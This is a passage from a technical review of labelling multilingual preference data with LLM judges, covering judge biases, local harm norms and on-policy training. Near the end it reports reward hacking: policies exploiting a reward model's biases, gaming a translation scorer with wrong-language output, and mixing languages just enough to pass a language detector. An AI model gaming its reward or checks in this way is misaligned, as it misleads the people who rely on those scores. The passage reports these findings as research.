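| Aya | Medium | 13.8% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Aya | Low | 26.6% | 16.4% | 38% |
| XL-Sum | High | 8.6% | 2.2% | 74% |
| XL-Sum | Medium | 12.3% | 1.2% | 90% |
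| XL-Sum | Low | 16.8% | 6.9% | 59% |

DIBJudge helped everywhere, but it helped proportionally least in the languages with the least data, where the problem was largest. In Yoruba on Aya, severity with DIBJudge was still 28.3 percent. The paper says low-resource languages improved the most, but these figures don't support that.

It's also unclear whether DIBJudge recognizes natural writing any better. The team trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text using the judge's internal representations. It was right 82.4 percent of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance, with the representation DIBJudge uses for its verdicts. If the judge can't tell the two kinds of text apart, it can reject a machine version for its errors but has no basis for preferring the more natural of two correct answers. A developer who wants a chat model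 to sound like a native speaker needs the judge to make that distinction.

A simpler precaution is to compare only pairs in which both responses are translations or neither is. The judge may still favour smoother or more English-like phrasing, but it can no longer choose a response based on whether it was translated.

### Judges and their own model families

Judges also tend to favour responses from related models, and Mikhailov and colleagues found this in languages other than English. They collected responses from five model families and looked at twelve pairs of a judge and a generator from the same family. In nine pairs, the judge chose the generator's responses more often than people and unrelated judges did. The preference was clearest for overall quality and naturalness, the two criteria closest to what developers ask judges to label.

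A judge that favors long answers can appear to favor models from its own family. In Urdu, GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 313 words and Claude's 128, so a GPT judge that favored long answers would often choose GPT-4o mini's. The comparison with unrelated judges removes much of this problem, as long as those judges favor long answers about as strongly.

Pooling the judges didn't help. A majority vote of the five best judges agreed with people on 68.2 percent of judgments, compared with 68.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Asking the judges to explain their verdicts didn't reliably improve agreement either. Their explanations often supported verdicts that contradicted the human ones, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the label is right.

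For the translation models described earlier, Rei and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the reward model. They do not report how strongly the Gemma-based reward models favoured Gemma's answers or how much the change improved the finished model. They kept a Gemma-based reward model for choosing fine-tuning answers. None of those candidates came from Gemma 2, so a preference for its own family could do no direct harm there. The Gemma-based model also needed much less compute than the replacement.

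Translation pairs also went through a cross-check. One automatic quality measure picked the best and worst of 24 candidate translations. A second measure and Llama 3.3 then checked whether the supposed best was better, with Llama looking mainly at fluency and whether the translation followed the user's instructions. This check is likely to reject a pair labeled because of a quirk in the first measure, but it would miss a bias shared by both measures and Llama.

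### Length and position

Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer response more often than people did. The comparison with people matters because a longer response may be better, for example when it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. The size of the bias varied by language and criterion, but outside English the benchmark has only about 20 prompts and 86 to 200 pairs per language, too few to estimate the bias precisely in any one language.

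A length penalty reduced length bias in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it counts characters, so it is weaker in Chinese, which usually needs far fewer characters than Spanish to express the same content. The developer can set the penalty separately for each language, or keep only pairs of similar length, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did in their tests. DIBJudge lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to 0.31 without training aimed at length, but the team measured this on a general preference dataset, not in a multilingual test.

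Position bias is the easiest to correct, though its strength also depends on the language. In Yin's experiment, every comparison appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first response about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 54.3 percent of the time in English, 56.9 percent in Chinese and 59.2 percent when the text mixed the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 49 and 53 percent. A developer who measured position bias only in English would have underestimated Gemini's bias on Chinese and mixed text.

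Human labels can also favour the first response. On every criterion except safety, Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the first response in 58 to 64 percent of the judgments that weren't ties. Either the annotators were also biased towards the first position, or the better generators' responses tended to appear there. In both cases, a judge biased towards the first response would agree with these labels more often than the quality of its judgments warranted.

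Developers can also use the damaged responses from *BabelJudge* to measure position bias in each language. They show the judge the original and damaged versions of a response in both orders. If the judge picks whichever response comes first both times, position decided at least one of its verdicts. This method works for position because swapping the responses doesn't change their content.

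## Labelling harm and local norms

A response that gives 17 × 6 as 102 is better in every country than one that gives 96, but a label about harm or manners also depends on who reads the response. Suppose a mother asks how to keep her baby healthy, and one of two equally sound answers calls the child a "little monkey". The phrase is affectionate in English, but the annotation guidelines given to prompt writers for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describe it as very offensive in Persian. An English label for this pair could therefore be wrong in Persian even if the translation is perfect.

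The language of a prompt is a poor guide to which community's norms apply. If a dataset records only that a prompt is in French, it doesn't show whether the user is in Geneva or Dakar. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compares labels that people from several countries gave to posts in English. People from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than randomly formed groups did. A single country can also have several languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine models were given the official booklets for Swiss referendums and prompted to vote, and some models' positions changed with the language of the question.

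### The Multilingual Alignment Prism

Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw harmful answers from a chat model. The 7,419 prompts cover categories such as hate speech and self-harm. The writers marked each one as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognize a global harm, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Recognizing a local harm takes knowledge of a culture, its history or its slang. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. To recognize the harm, a judge needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. Local harms make up 34 percent of the prompts, ranging from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino.

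The local category combines two problems. The Badjao prompt calls for local knowledge but not a local rule, because anyone who learns who the Badjao are can see the harm in it. The guidelines also class a Punjabi question about consuming marijuana as local, because many countries allow it. In that case, communities disagree about whether there is any harm. The writers also found the distinction difficult, and the guidelines warn that many submissions had got it wrong.

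Models did most of the remaining work:

| Part of the experiment | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Original harmful prompts and their global or local marks | Paid native speakers |
| Further harmful prompts | Command R+, rewording 100 of the human prompts per language |
| Responses to harmful prompts | Command R+ and Aya 23 35B |
| General prompts | UltraFeedback, machine-translated |
| Responses to general prompts | UltraFeedback's chosen response, machine-translated, and a new one from Command R+ |
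| All preference labels | GPT-4 |
| Verdicts on the trained models | GPT-4, with native speakers checking a sample |

No native speaker chose between the responses in any training pair. Even for a local harm, the recorded preference is GPT-4's.

The main training mixture combined 5,457 safety pairs with 30,000 general ones in six of the languages (all except Serbian and Filipino). The policy was an early version of Aya 23 8B. The table shows the share of its responses that GPT-4 judged harmful and its win rate against the original model on ordinary questions. The harm evaluation used the same translated prompts in every language. The win-rate comparisons allowed ties, as Dang and colleagues' did.

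| Training | Harmful responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on a randomly chosen response from each pair | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |

Fine-tuning on the preferred responses worked better than fine-tuning on random ones, so GPT-4's labels were informative, at least with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding DPO improved general answers but not safety, and the resulting model had the lowest translation scores of the five models.

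On the human-written prompts, fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful responses by 79.0 percent in Arabic and 72.4 percent in Hindi, but by only 32.1 percent in French, where responses to local prompts became more harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that languages with less training data in the original model had more room to improve.

They also varied the kind of harm in the training data. These are the percentages of harmful responses after fine-tuning and DPO:

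| Safety examples used in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local examples alone gave the best results for both kinds of prompt. The advantage was much smaller without DPO, and it is unclear why adding global examples would make a model handle global harms worse. Still, the experiment gives no evidence of a trade-off between protecting against local harms and protecting against global ones.

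The human check makes all these figures less certain. On a sample of prompts, native speakers judged 56.7 percent of the original model's responses harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8 percent harmful. After fine-tuning and DPO, those shares were 30.5 and 14.4 percent. Aakanksha and colleagues describe agreement between GPT-4 and the native speakers as high, at 66.8 percent for the original model and 79.7 percent for the trained one. But together, these figures mean that GPT-4 missed about half of the original model's harmful responses and about 60 percent of the trained model's. Training still reduced the share of responses judged harmful, by 46 percent according to the native speakers and 53 percent according to GPT-4. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for local harms, where a judge is most likely to lack the necessary knowledge.

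The same weakness could affect the training labels. If GPT-4 fails to detect the harm in a response, it may label that response as the better one because it is more helpful.

### One standard or several?

The best argument for using one standard everywhere is that a person's protection shouldn't depend on the majority's views where they live. Suppose an employer asks whether to hire a well-qualified woman or a less qualified man with a family to support. Labels based on equal treatment would rank a response recommending the woman higher everywhere, while labels based on local opinion would rank one recommending the man higher wherever most people think men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs.

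In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset from an international survey of values, using answers from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. For each respondent, models wrote prompts, each with a preferred response that matched the person's answers and a rejected response that took a contrasting view, producing about 500,000 pairs, all in English. The team kept the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or that men should have more right to jobs than women, the preferred response defends that view. They then trained models for five of the countries. On average, the models moved closer to their target country's values on seven of nine dimensions, but hardly changed on gender equality. The team suggests that the original model's safety training may have conflicted with the new labels.

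The best argument for local standards is that many preferences harm nobody, so a single standard would impose one community's taste on everyone else. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through the user's faith, and the other says that healing takes time. Under a single standard the same response wins everywhere, while local standards can favour the religious response where users want it and the secular one elsewhere.

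People in different countries agree on a lot. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. A model that ranked the same responses by OpenAI's written rules agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. However, all the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

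The two arguments are strongest for different kinds of pair. The hiring advice could harm a third person, while the words of comfort affect only the user. A developer could therefore apply one rule to responses that endanger or discriminate against other people, and collect local labels for tone, manners and belief. The marijuana question doesn't clearly belong to either group. "Follow the law where the user lives" is a single standard, but a developer can't tell where the user lives from the language of the prompt alone.

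### How well do model labels match local raters?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four responses. Three of these expressed different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus personal freedom. Opinions varied widely within every country. A single "Indian" label would therefore misrepresent many Indians, even if it correctly recorded the majority's choice.

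The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores leaned towards secular and individualist values, and their range covered only 41 percent of the human participants' scores. This figure describes the models' responses, not how they would label them, but a narrow range of responses limits the labels too. If every generator gives a secular answer to the grieving user, no labeller can record a preference for a religious one. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four independently sampled responses contained at least one traditional answer. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

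When the team trained models to favour particular values, win rates stayed close to chance with responses from 21 different models but rose to roughly 70 to 90 percent with varied responses from a single model. In both cases, a judge based on GPT-4o chose the response that better matched a value named in its instructions. On the survey's responses, the judge identified the right response 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the language and the value. A model can therefore label responses according to values it wouldn't express by default, if someone tells it which values to apply.

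The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can measure how much people disagree instead of treating one person's choice as the community's.

Raters agree much more on questions of cultural knowledge. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about subjects such as customs, proverbs and everyday manners. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated responses from nine models for cultural appropriateness. Agreement between first and second raters was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.93, but it had a human reference answer to compare each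 response with. A judge labelling a new dataset usually has no such reference.

CARE also offers a rough comparison of human and model labels. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores out of 10 for four small models' answers about Chinese culture:

| Training data | Subject of the questions | Source of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.27 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | General | People | 5.03 |
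| UltraFeedback, translated | General | GPT-4 | 5.35 |
| CARE, using MAPO | Cultural | Models | 5.58 |
| CARE, using DPO | Cultural | Native speakers | 5.75 |

Native speakers' labels on cultural questions helped most. Model-derived labels on those questions gave about 70 percent of that improvement across all three cultures, and human labels on general questions did not help. In this test, choosing relevant questions seems to have mattered more than who labelled them, although the two CARE runs also used different training methods.

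The more recent *IndicSafe* (2026) reports better agreement on safety than the Prism. It compares GPT-4o with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 responses from a South Asian safety test and reports a kappa of 0.64, while the Prism's figures imply about 0.4. But the IndicSafe annotators followed guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. The result therefore shows that people and the model applied the same standard similarly, but not whether the annotators would have chosen that standard themselves.

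Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Evaluators chose the PLURAL-trained model's response over the original model's 72 percent of the time in India and 71 percent in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The team used the prompts on which the models' values differed most, so the contrast would be smaller in ordinary chat. Someone may also recognize a response as typical of their country and still prefer the other one.

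### Principles written for one country

A developer can write local preferences down for the judge instead of inferring them from examples. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model, uses a charter of 11 articles that draws on national traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. For prompts on controversial subjects, the judge, Qwen3 32B, received the full charter, scored each response from 1 to 9, and then compared the five highest-scoring responses in pairs. A general reward model handled all other prompts.

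The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those who gave an opinion, average agreement with the articles was 97.3 percent. But the articles include broad principles, such as preventing harm and using verified facts, that people in many other countries would probably accept too. To test the judge, the team had a model make good responses progressively worse and checked whether the judge's scores tracked the decline. This test doesn't show whether Swiss residents would rank two answers about immigration in the same order as the judge.

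A charter also can't supply facts that a judge lacks. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that the smaller Apertus model described "Kinder der Landstrasse" as a charitable programme for children in rural areas. The programme took Yenish children from their families, and the Swiss government later apologized. A judge without this information could give the answer a high score for being clear and respectful.

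*C3AI* (2025) finds that positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, match people's preferences better than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". A developer who translates a charter would need to check that the judge makes the same choices with each version.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to include disagreement in such a document, with Denmark as the example. A provision is settled if people agree on it after discussion. It is contested if a lasting disagreement over values divides communities, and the document then keeps both the main and minority versions. If a provision is underdetermined, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict, the decision waits until the circumstances are known. A preference dataset could follow the same plan by giving a contested pair two labels,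 each marked with the community that supports it. So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested only the drafting process, in a computer simulation. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules when up to 55 percent of citizens acted in bad faith, but the simulation gave half the committee's seats to developers and assumed they were all honest.

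## Training on imperfect labels

Every labelling model makes mistakes, but the policy doesn't learn all of them. How many it learns depends largely on who wrote the responses. A judge that can't write natural Norwegian may still recognize the more helpful of two Norwegian answers. If a fluent policy wrote both answers, neither contains the judge's awkward Norwegian, so the policy can't learn it from them. If both answers are poor translations, the policy may pick up their wording even when the label is right.

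Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy makes the DPO loss as small as possible for a given dataset:

$$p(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As before, $q(y)$ is the reference model's probability for response $y$. The term $w(y)$ is how often $y$ appears as a chosen response, and $l(y)$ is how often it appears as a rejected one. The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Anything equally common among chosen and rejected responses cancels out.

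Suppose a policy writes stiff Norwegian in 25 percent of its responses and natural Norwegian in the rest. If the judge ignores style, 25 percent of both the chosen and the rejected responses are stiff, and training doesn't change the policy's share of stiff responses. If the judge mildly prefers stiffness, perhaps 30 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones are stiff. The best policy under this loss then writes stiffly 36 percent of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and almost 99 percent of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting. The judge's preference for stiffness has no effect if the policy never writes stiffly, because there are no stiff responses to choose.

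Real training usually stops long before this limit. The formula also treats every response separately, whereas a real model that learns to favour one response changes its probabilities for similar ones too. But the formula still explains why DPO should copy fewer of a generator's habits than imitation training, which copies everything in the chosen response.

### A fluent policy from a less fluent judge

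Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested this in Norwegian Bokmål, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. They wanted a chat model that wrote natural Norwegian, but they had no Norwegian examples of good chat responses. Their method had three stages:

1. They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of the Mistral Nemo model with further pretraining on Norwegian text.
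2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 English examples, once through, so that it learned to answer a user.
3. They trained it with reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian responses. At each step it wrote eight responses to each of 128 machine-translated prompts, and an LLM judge scored every response from 1 to 10.

The judge was the chat version of Mistral Nemo, which has the same origin as the policy but writes worse Norwegian than the policy does. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and capped the score at 2 for an English answer to a Norwegian question. They didn't include fluency as a separate criterion. The judge also had a human-written English answer to the same prompt, which made comparing the Norwegian answers much easier.

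For comparison, the team fine-tuned the model from the end of the second stage on the same dataset's human-written answers, translated into Norwegian by a 72-billion-parameter Tower+ model. Five native speakers then compared responses from the on-policy model, the translated-data model and Mistral Nemo. Each person read 300 pairs of responses (three pairings for each of 100 prompts), which took 15 to 20 hours. They judged only fluency and could call a tie, which counted as half a win.

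The on-policy model won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with the translated-data model and 91.8 percent of those with its own judge. The first figure has a sampling error of about 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. The translated-data model was also fairly good, since the annotators found the two equally fluent in a third of cases, and its faults were occasional and small. In one response it wrote "på en natt i mai", copying the English "on a night in May", where Norwegian needs only "en natt i mai".

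The two models differ both in training method and in whose responses they learned from. The comparison therefore shows that the on-policy recipe as a whole beat the usual one, but not how much of the gain came from avoiding translated text.

To test other judges more cheaply, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer. They trained it on corrected essays by language learners and on Norwegian sentences paired with versions translated into English and back. When the annotators preferred one response, the scorer rated it higher 85.5 percent of the time. They then trained a policy with each of eight judges. The table gives each judge's win rate on Norwegian writing tasks, its fluency score and that of the policy trained with it.

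| Judge | Writing tasks | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 29.7 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 70.4 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20.2 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.9 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.2 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.067, but with only eight judges, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.74. The ranges are better evidence. Fluency varies by 45 points among the judges but by only 2 among the policies, and even the policy trained on the least fluent judge's labels scored 93.1.

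The team also saw no clear link between a policy's fluency and the judge's other skills. However, the published scores give a correlation of 0.77 between the judge's performance on Norwegian tasks and the policy's fluency, so a judge that handles those tasks well may help a little. Any effect is small, because all eight policies score within about 2 points of one another.

Training on translated text affected fluency more than the choice of judge did. Translating the 1,000 English examples from the second stage into Norwegian lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0, even though the reinforcement learning that followed used only the policy's own responses.

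### Why a biased judge can still train a fluent policy

These results need not conflict with the evidence that judges sometimes prefer machine-translated text, because a judge can reward translationese only if some of the candidates contain it. In DIBJudge, Zhang and colleagues had judges choose between a human text and a version that had gone through machine translation. In Samuel and colleagues' study, one fluent policy wrote all eight responses, so the judges never faced that choice.

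A policy that already writes some translationese lacks this protection. Its responses to a prompt will vary in naturalness, and a biased judge can prefer the less natural ones, as in the example of the stiff policy. The run that began with translated examples is consistent with this, though the judge may only have failed to correct an existing fault.

The judge also has to understand the language. All eight judges answered 86 to 92 percent of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. Norwegian has only about five million speakers, but it has several pretrained models, and it is close enough to Swedish, Danish and English for general models to read it well. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* reports that in Bashkir, judges' scores for the quality of the language didn't significantly track those of native speakers. The judges'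 average scores for the models ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while native speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. Nobody has repeated the Norwegian experiment in a language that judges read as poorly as Bashkir.

### Pairs from the policy's own responses

In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues used on-policy responses for DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They trained two policies, EuroLLM-9B and a three-billion-parameter Aya model, on 20,000 English prompts and their machine translations into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each policy wrote 64 responses per prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model with English preference data, scored them.

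For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response whose score was closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$ became the rejected one, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. For example, if the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 6, the target is 0. If the best response scores 22 and the worst four score 3, 1, −4 and −9, the response that scored 22 is chosen and the one that scored 1 is rejected.

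The rule skips the very worst responses, which may be gibberish, to get a bad answer that still resembles an attempt at the task. This doesn't always work. In one published example, the user asks about a drain plug and the response near the target brings up autonomous vehicles.

The team justifies using an English-trained reward model by arguing that it only has to rank responses within a language. That is true of the runs that trained on one language at a time. But in the runs that trained on all seven languages together, the chosen and rejected responses could be in different languages, with the prompt in the language of the chosen one. Those pairs depend on how the reward model scores one language against another, and they also teach the policy to answer in the user's language. When the team put the prompt in the language of the rejected response instead, EuroLLM's French score fell by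 4.7 points.

The main test was EuroEval, a collection of tasks such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and idioms. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's score, averaged over the seven languages, after training on all of them together. For the last column, the smaller Aya model wrote the responses.

| Training | EuroLLM's own responses | Aya's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the highest-scoring response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
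| DPO on the chosen and rejected responses | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Imitating the dataset's original answers, most of them translated, lowered the average by 6.3 points. DPO on EuroLLM's own responses raised the score in five of the seven languages, left Dutch unchanged and lowered Italian by 1.3 points. The gains were small, and the Aya model's scores changed by no more than 0.6 points in any setting. The paper reports that Aya improved in 11 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone and jointly with the others), but its table shows gains in 7.

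Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but their figures support that claim much better for imitation than for DPO. Training EuroLLM to copy another model's best responses lowered its score by almost 7 points, while training it to copy its own best responses did not lower it on average. For DPO, the difference between the two sources was only 0.2 points. It was larger when they trained on one language at a time (0.7 points against 0.1), but nearly all of that came from Italian, which has only three test sets. The formula from Pan and colleagues may explain why DPO is less sensitive: patterns typical of Aya appear in both the chosen and the rejected responses, so they largely cancel, whereas imitation copies them.

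The experiment also confounds the source of the responses with their quality, since the Aya model is a third of EuroLLM's size. A fairer test would use another model as good as EuroLLM. Cancellation doesn't always protect a policy, either. In the earlier experiment with translated UltraFeedback pairs, DPO made every model worse in Swahili and Bengali even though both responses in each pair were translations.

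Translating the prompts may not have helped much either. DPO on English pairs alone raised EuroLLM's average in the other six languages by about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.9 for DPO on pairs in each target language. Excluding Italian, the gains were 0.6 points with the English pairs and 0.3 with the target-language pairs.

The comparison with the two older methods is limited because neither was applied to EuroLLM. On the four languages the models shared, a published 13-billion-parameter MAPO model scored 2.6 to 7.4 points below the original EuroLLM, and a published 8-billion-parameter Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding model scored 3.6 to 10.0 points below it. These gaps may come from the models the methods started from. MAPO was also designed for mathematics.

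### Two judges, two results

EuroEval says little about the quality of a chat response, so the team also used m-ArenaHard, which has 498 open-ended prompts per language. Two LLM judges compared each policy trained on all seven languages with its original version. These are the win rates after a correction for length, where 50 means no change:

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen3.6 judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | Aya, Qwen3.6 judge | Aya, Magistral judge |
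|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

The judges agree that EuroLLM improved, but they disagree about Aya. Qwen3.6 gives it an average win rate of 61.0 percent and Magistral gives it 51.8. The team points out that Magistral is the weaker judge on M-RewardBench, and a judge that makes more random errors will produce win rates closer to 50 percent.

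Another possible explanation is that the Qwen3.6 judge shares some preferences with Skywork-Reward-V2, which supplied the labels, because Skywork-Reward-V2 was also built on a Qwen model. The study had no human evaluation that could settle the question.

EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh after separate training in each, according to the Qwen judge. These languages have much less data than French or German, but the team tested only languages that use the Latin alphabet.

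### Fixed or fresh responses

On-policy data can be generated before or during training. In *CROCO*'s main experiments, the policy wrote all its responses beforehand. *CROCO* also tests online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses as it learns and the reward model labels them immediately. On the Danish tasks, training on fixed pairs gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the original model.

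Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They also cite a proof by Pan and colleagues that online DPO amounts to imitating the chosen responses, but that proof assumes the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones are new, which wasn't the case here. The online run also drew 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. Zhang's team calls the result suggestive.

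A theoretical paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), supports the opposite conclusion. It shows that with large enough batches, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more useful responses and the next update has a smaller error. If the labelling model is biased, though, the target would include that bias. In practice, fresh responses worked well for Samuel and colleagues. They also gave Dang and colleagues' RLOO its lead over DPO, although their largest run soon declined. A developer who trains on fresh responses needs to watch for a similar decline and stop training in time.

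### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Another way to limit the damage from bad labels is to change how much each pair counts. *CAPO* drops DPO's reference model and adds a term for confidence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\log P(y_w) - \log P(y_l)] + \alpha\,\frac{\log P(y_w)}{\log P(y_l)}\right)$$

$P$ is the policy's probability for a response, and $\alpha$, set to 2, is the weight of the new term. The paper argues that the same gap between two responses can mean different things in different languages, partly because models split some languages into more tokens. A ratio should adjust for this. The paper describes the ratio as large when the policy clearly favours the chosen response and small when the pair is doubtful.

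As printed, the formula does the reverse, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. If the two logarithms are −20 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, the policy ranks the pair correctly and the ratio is 0.5. If the values are swapped, the ranking is wrong and the ratio is 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the added term cuts the loss for the wrongly ranked pair from 2.13 to 0.13. Training on this formula would largely ignore pairs that the policy ranks differently from the label. That could help if many labels are wrong, but it would also discard the most needed corrections.

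The labels in this experiment came from people who corrected machine translations. The corrected version was the chosen response, and the uncorrected version was the rejected one. There were 100 such pairs for translation from English into each of eight languages. Even these labels had faults. In a German example that the paper prints, the two responses are identical, so a model can't learn a preference from them.

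Llama 3.1 8B then answered MT-Bench questions in seven languages, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it out of 10. The average was 7.03 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. Almost half of CAPO's lead over DPO came from Chinese. The paper also reports that CAPO was at least 16 percent better at assigning the corrected translation a higher probability. This measure favours CAPO, because CAPO trains the model on exactly that quantity, while DPO trains it on the change from the reference model. Because CAPO both drops the reference model and adds the ratio, the results don't show which change helped.

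### What on-policy data can't fix

Samuel and colleagues stress that on-policy training preserves fluency but can't suddenly teach it. If a policy writes poor Yoruba, all eight responses given to the judge will be poor, including the best one. The remedy is more pretraining on Yoruba text, or preference pairs that include good Yoruba from another source.

Missing knowledge causes the same problem. If all 64 responses to a question about Welsh history give the wrong date, the chosen response will contain a wrong date. If one of them is right, the judge has to identify it. The English reference answers in the Norwegian experiment helped with this, but developers rarely have such answers for questions about local matters.

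The policy can also learn to exploit the labelling model. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with a GPT-5 judge wrote responses 30 percent longer than models trained partly on fixed rules. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). When the target language was Chinese, it gave high scores to a Korean translation (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08) and a Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end (−2.05). Policies trained on such scores could learn to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

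In a fixed dataset, a single response in the wrong language would be one bad label. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy produces more of whatever scores well, so a rare scoring mistake can become common. Liu and colleagues fixed much of the problem by giving a score of −25 to any translation in the wrong language and rewarding translations whose words matched those of the source.

A simple language check may miss text that mixes languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a policy that mixed Chinese and English words into its Thai reasoning while keeping just enough Thai to pass the detector. Liu and colleagues had found that their detector missed such mixtures, so they added a second tool to detect language switches within a text.

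The best estimate of how much of an apparent improvement people can see comes from Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*. They trained a small Qwen3 policy on its own responses, with scores from a judge that had learned from human ratings in 47 language varieties. They left out questions about local facts because their judges handled those badly. Native speakers of ten varieties and a second judge, also trained on the human ratings, then compared the policy with its original version:

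| Evaluator | Better | Worse | Gain in average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Native speakers | 55.7% | 35.2% | 0.36 |

People agreed with the judges that the policy had improved, but they saw less than half as much gain and found the policy worse more than three times as often. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the judges may reward a caricature of how native speakers write.

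## Checking a dataset before it is used

A finished dataset can look sound even if its labels mostly record which response was longer. Someone who has to accept or reject it can work through six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Count the usable pairs in each language after filtering.
2. Check the language of every response.
3. Test how well trivial rules, such as "choose the longer response", predict the labels.
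4. Swap the order of the responses in a sample and have the judge label them again.
5. Have native speakers label a blind sample in each language.
6. Train a small model on the data, then evaluate it with a different judge and with people.

It makes sense to decide language by language, because the same dataset may be good enough in German and useless in Urdu.

### Counting pairs and checking languages

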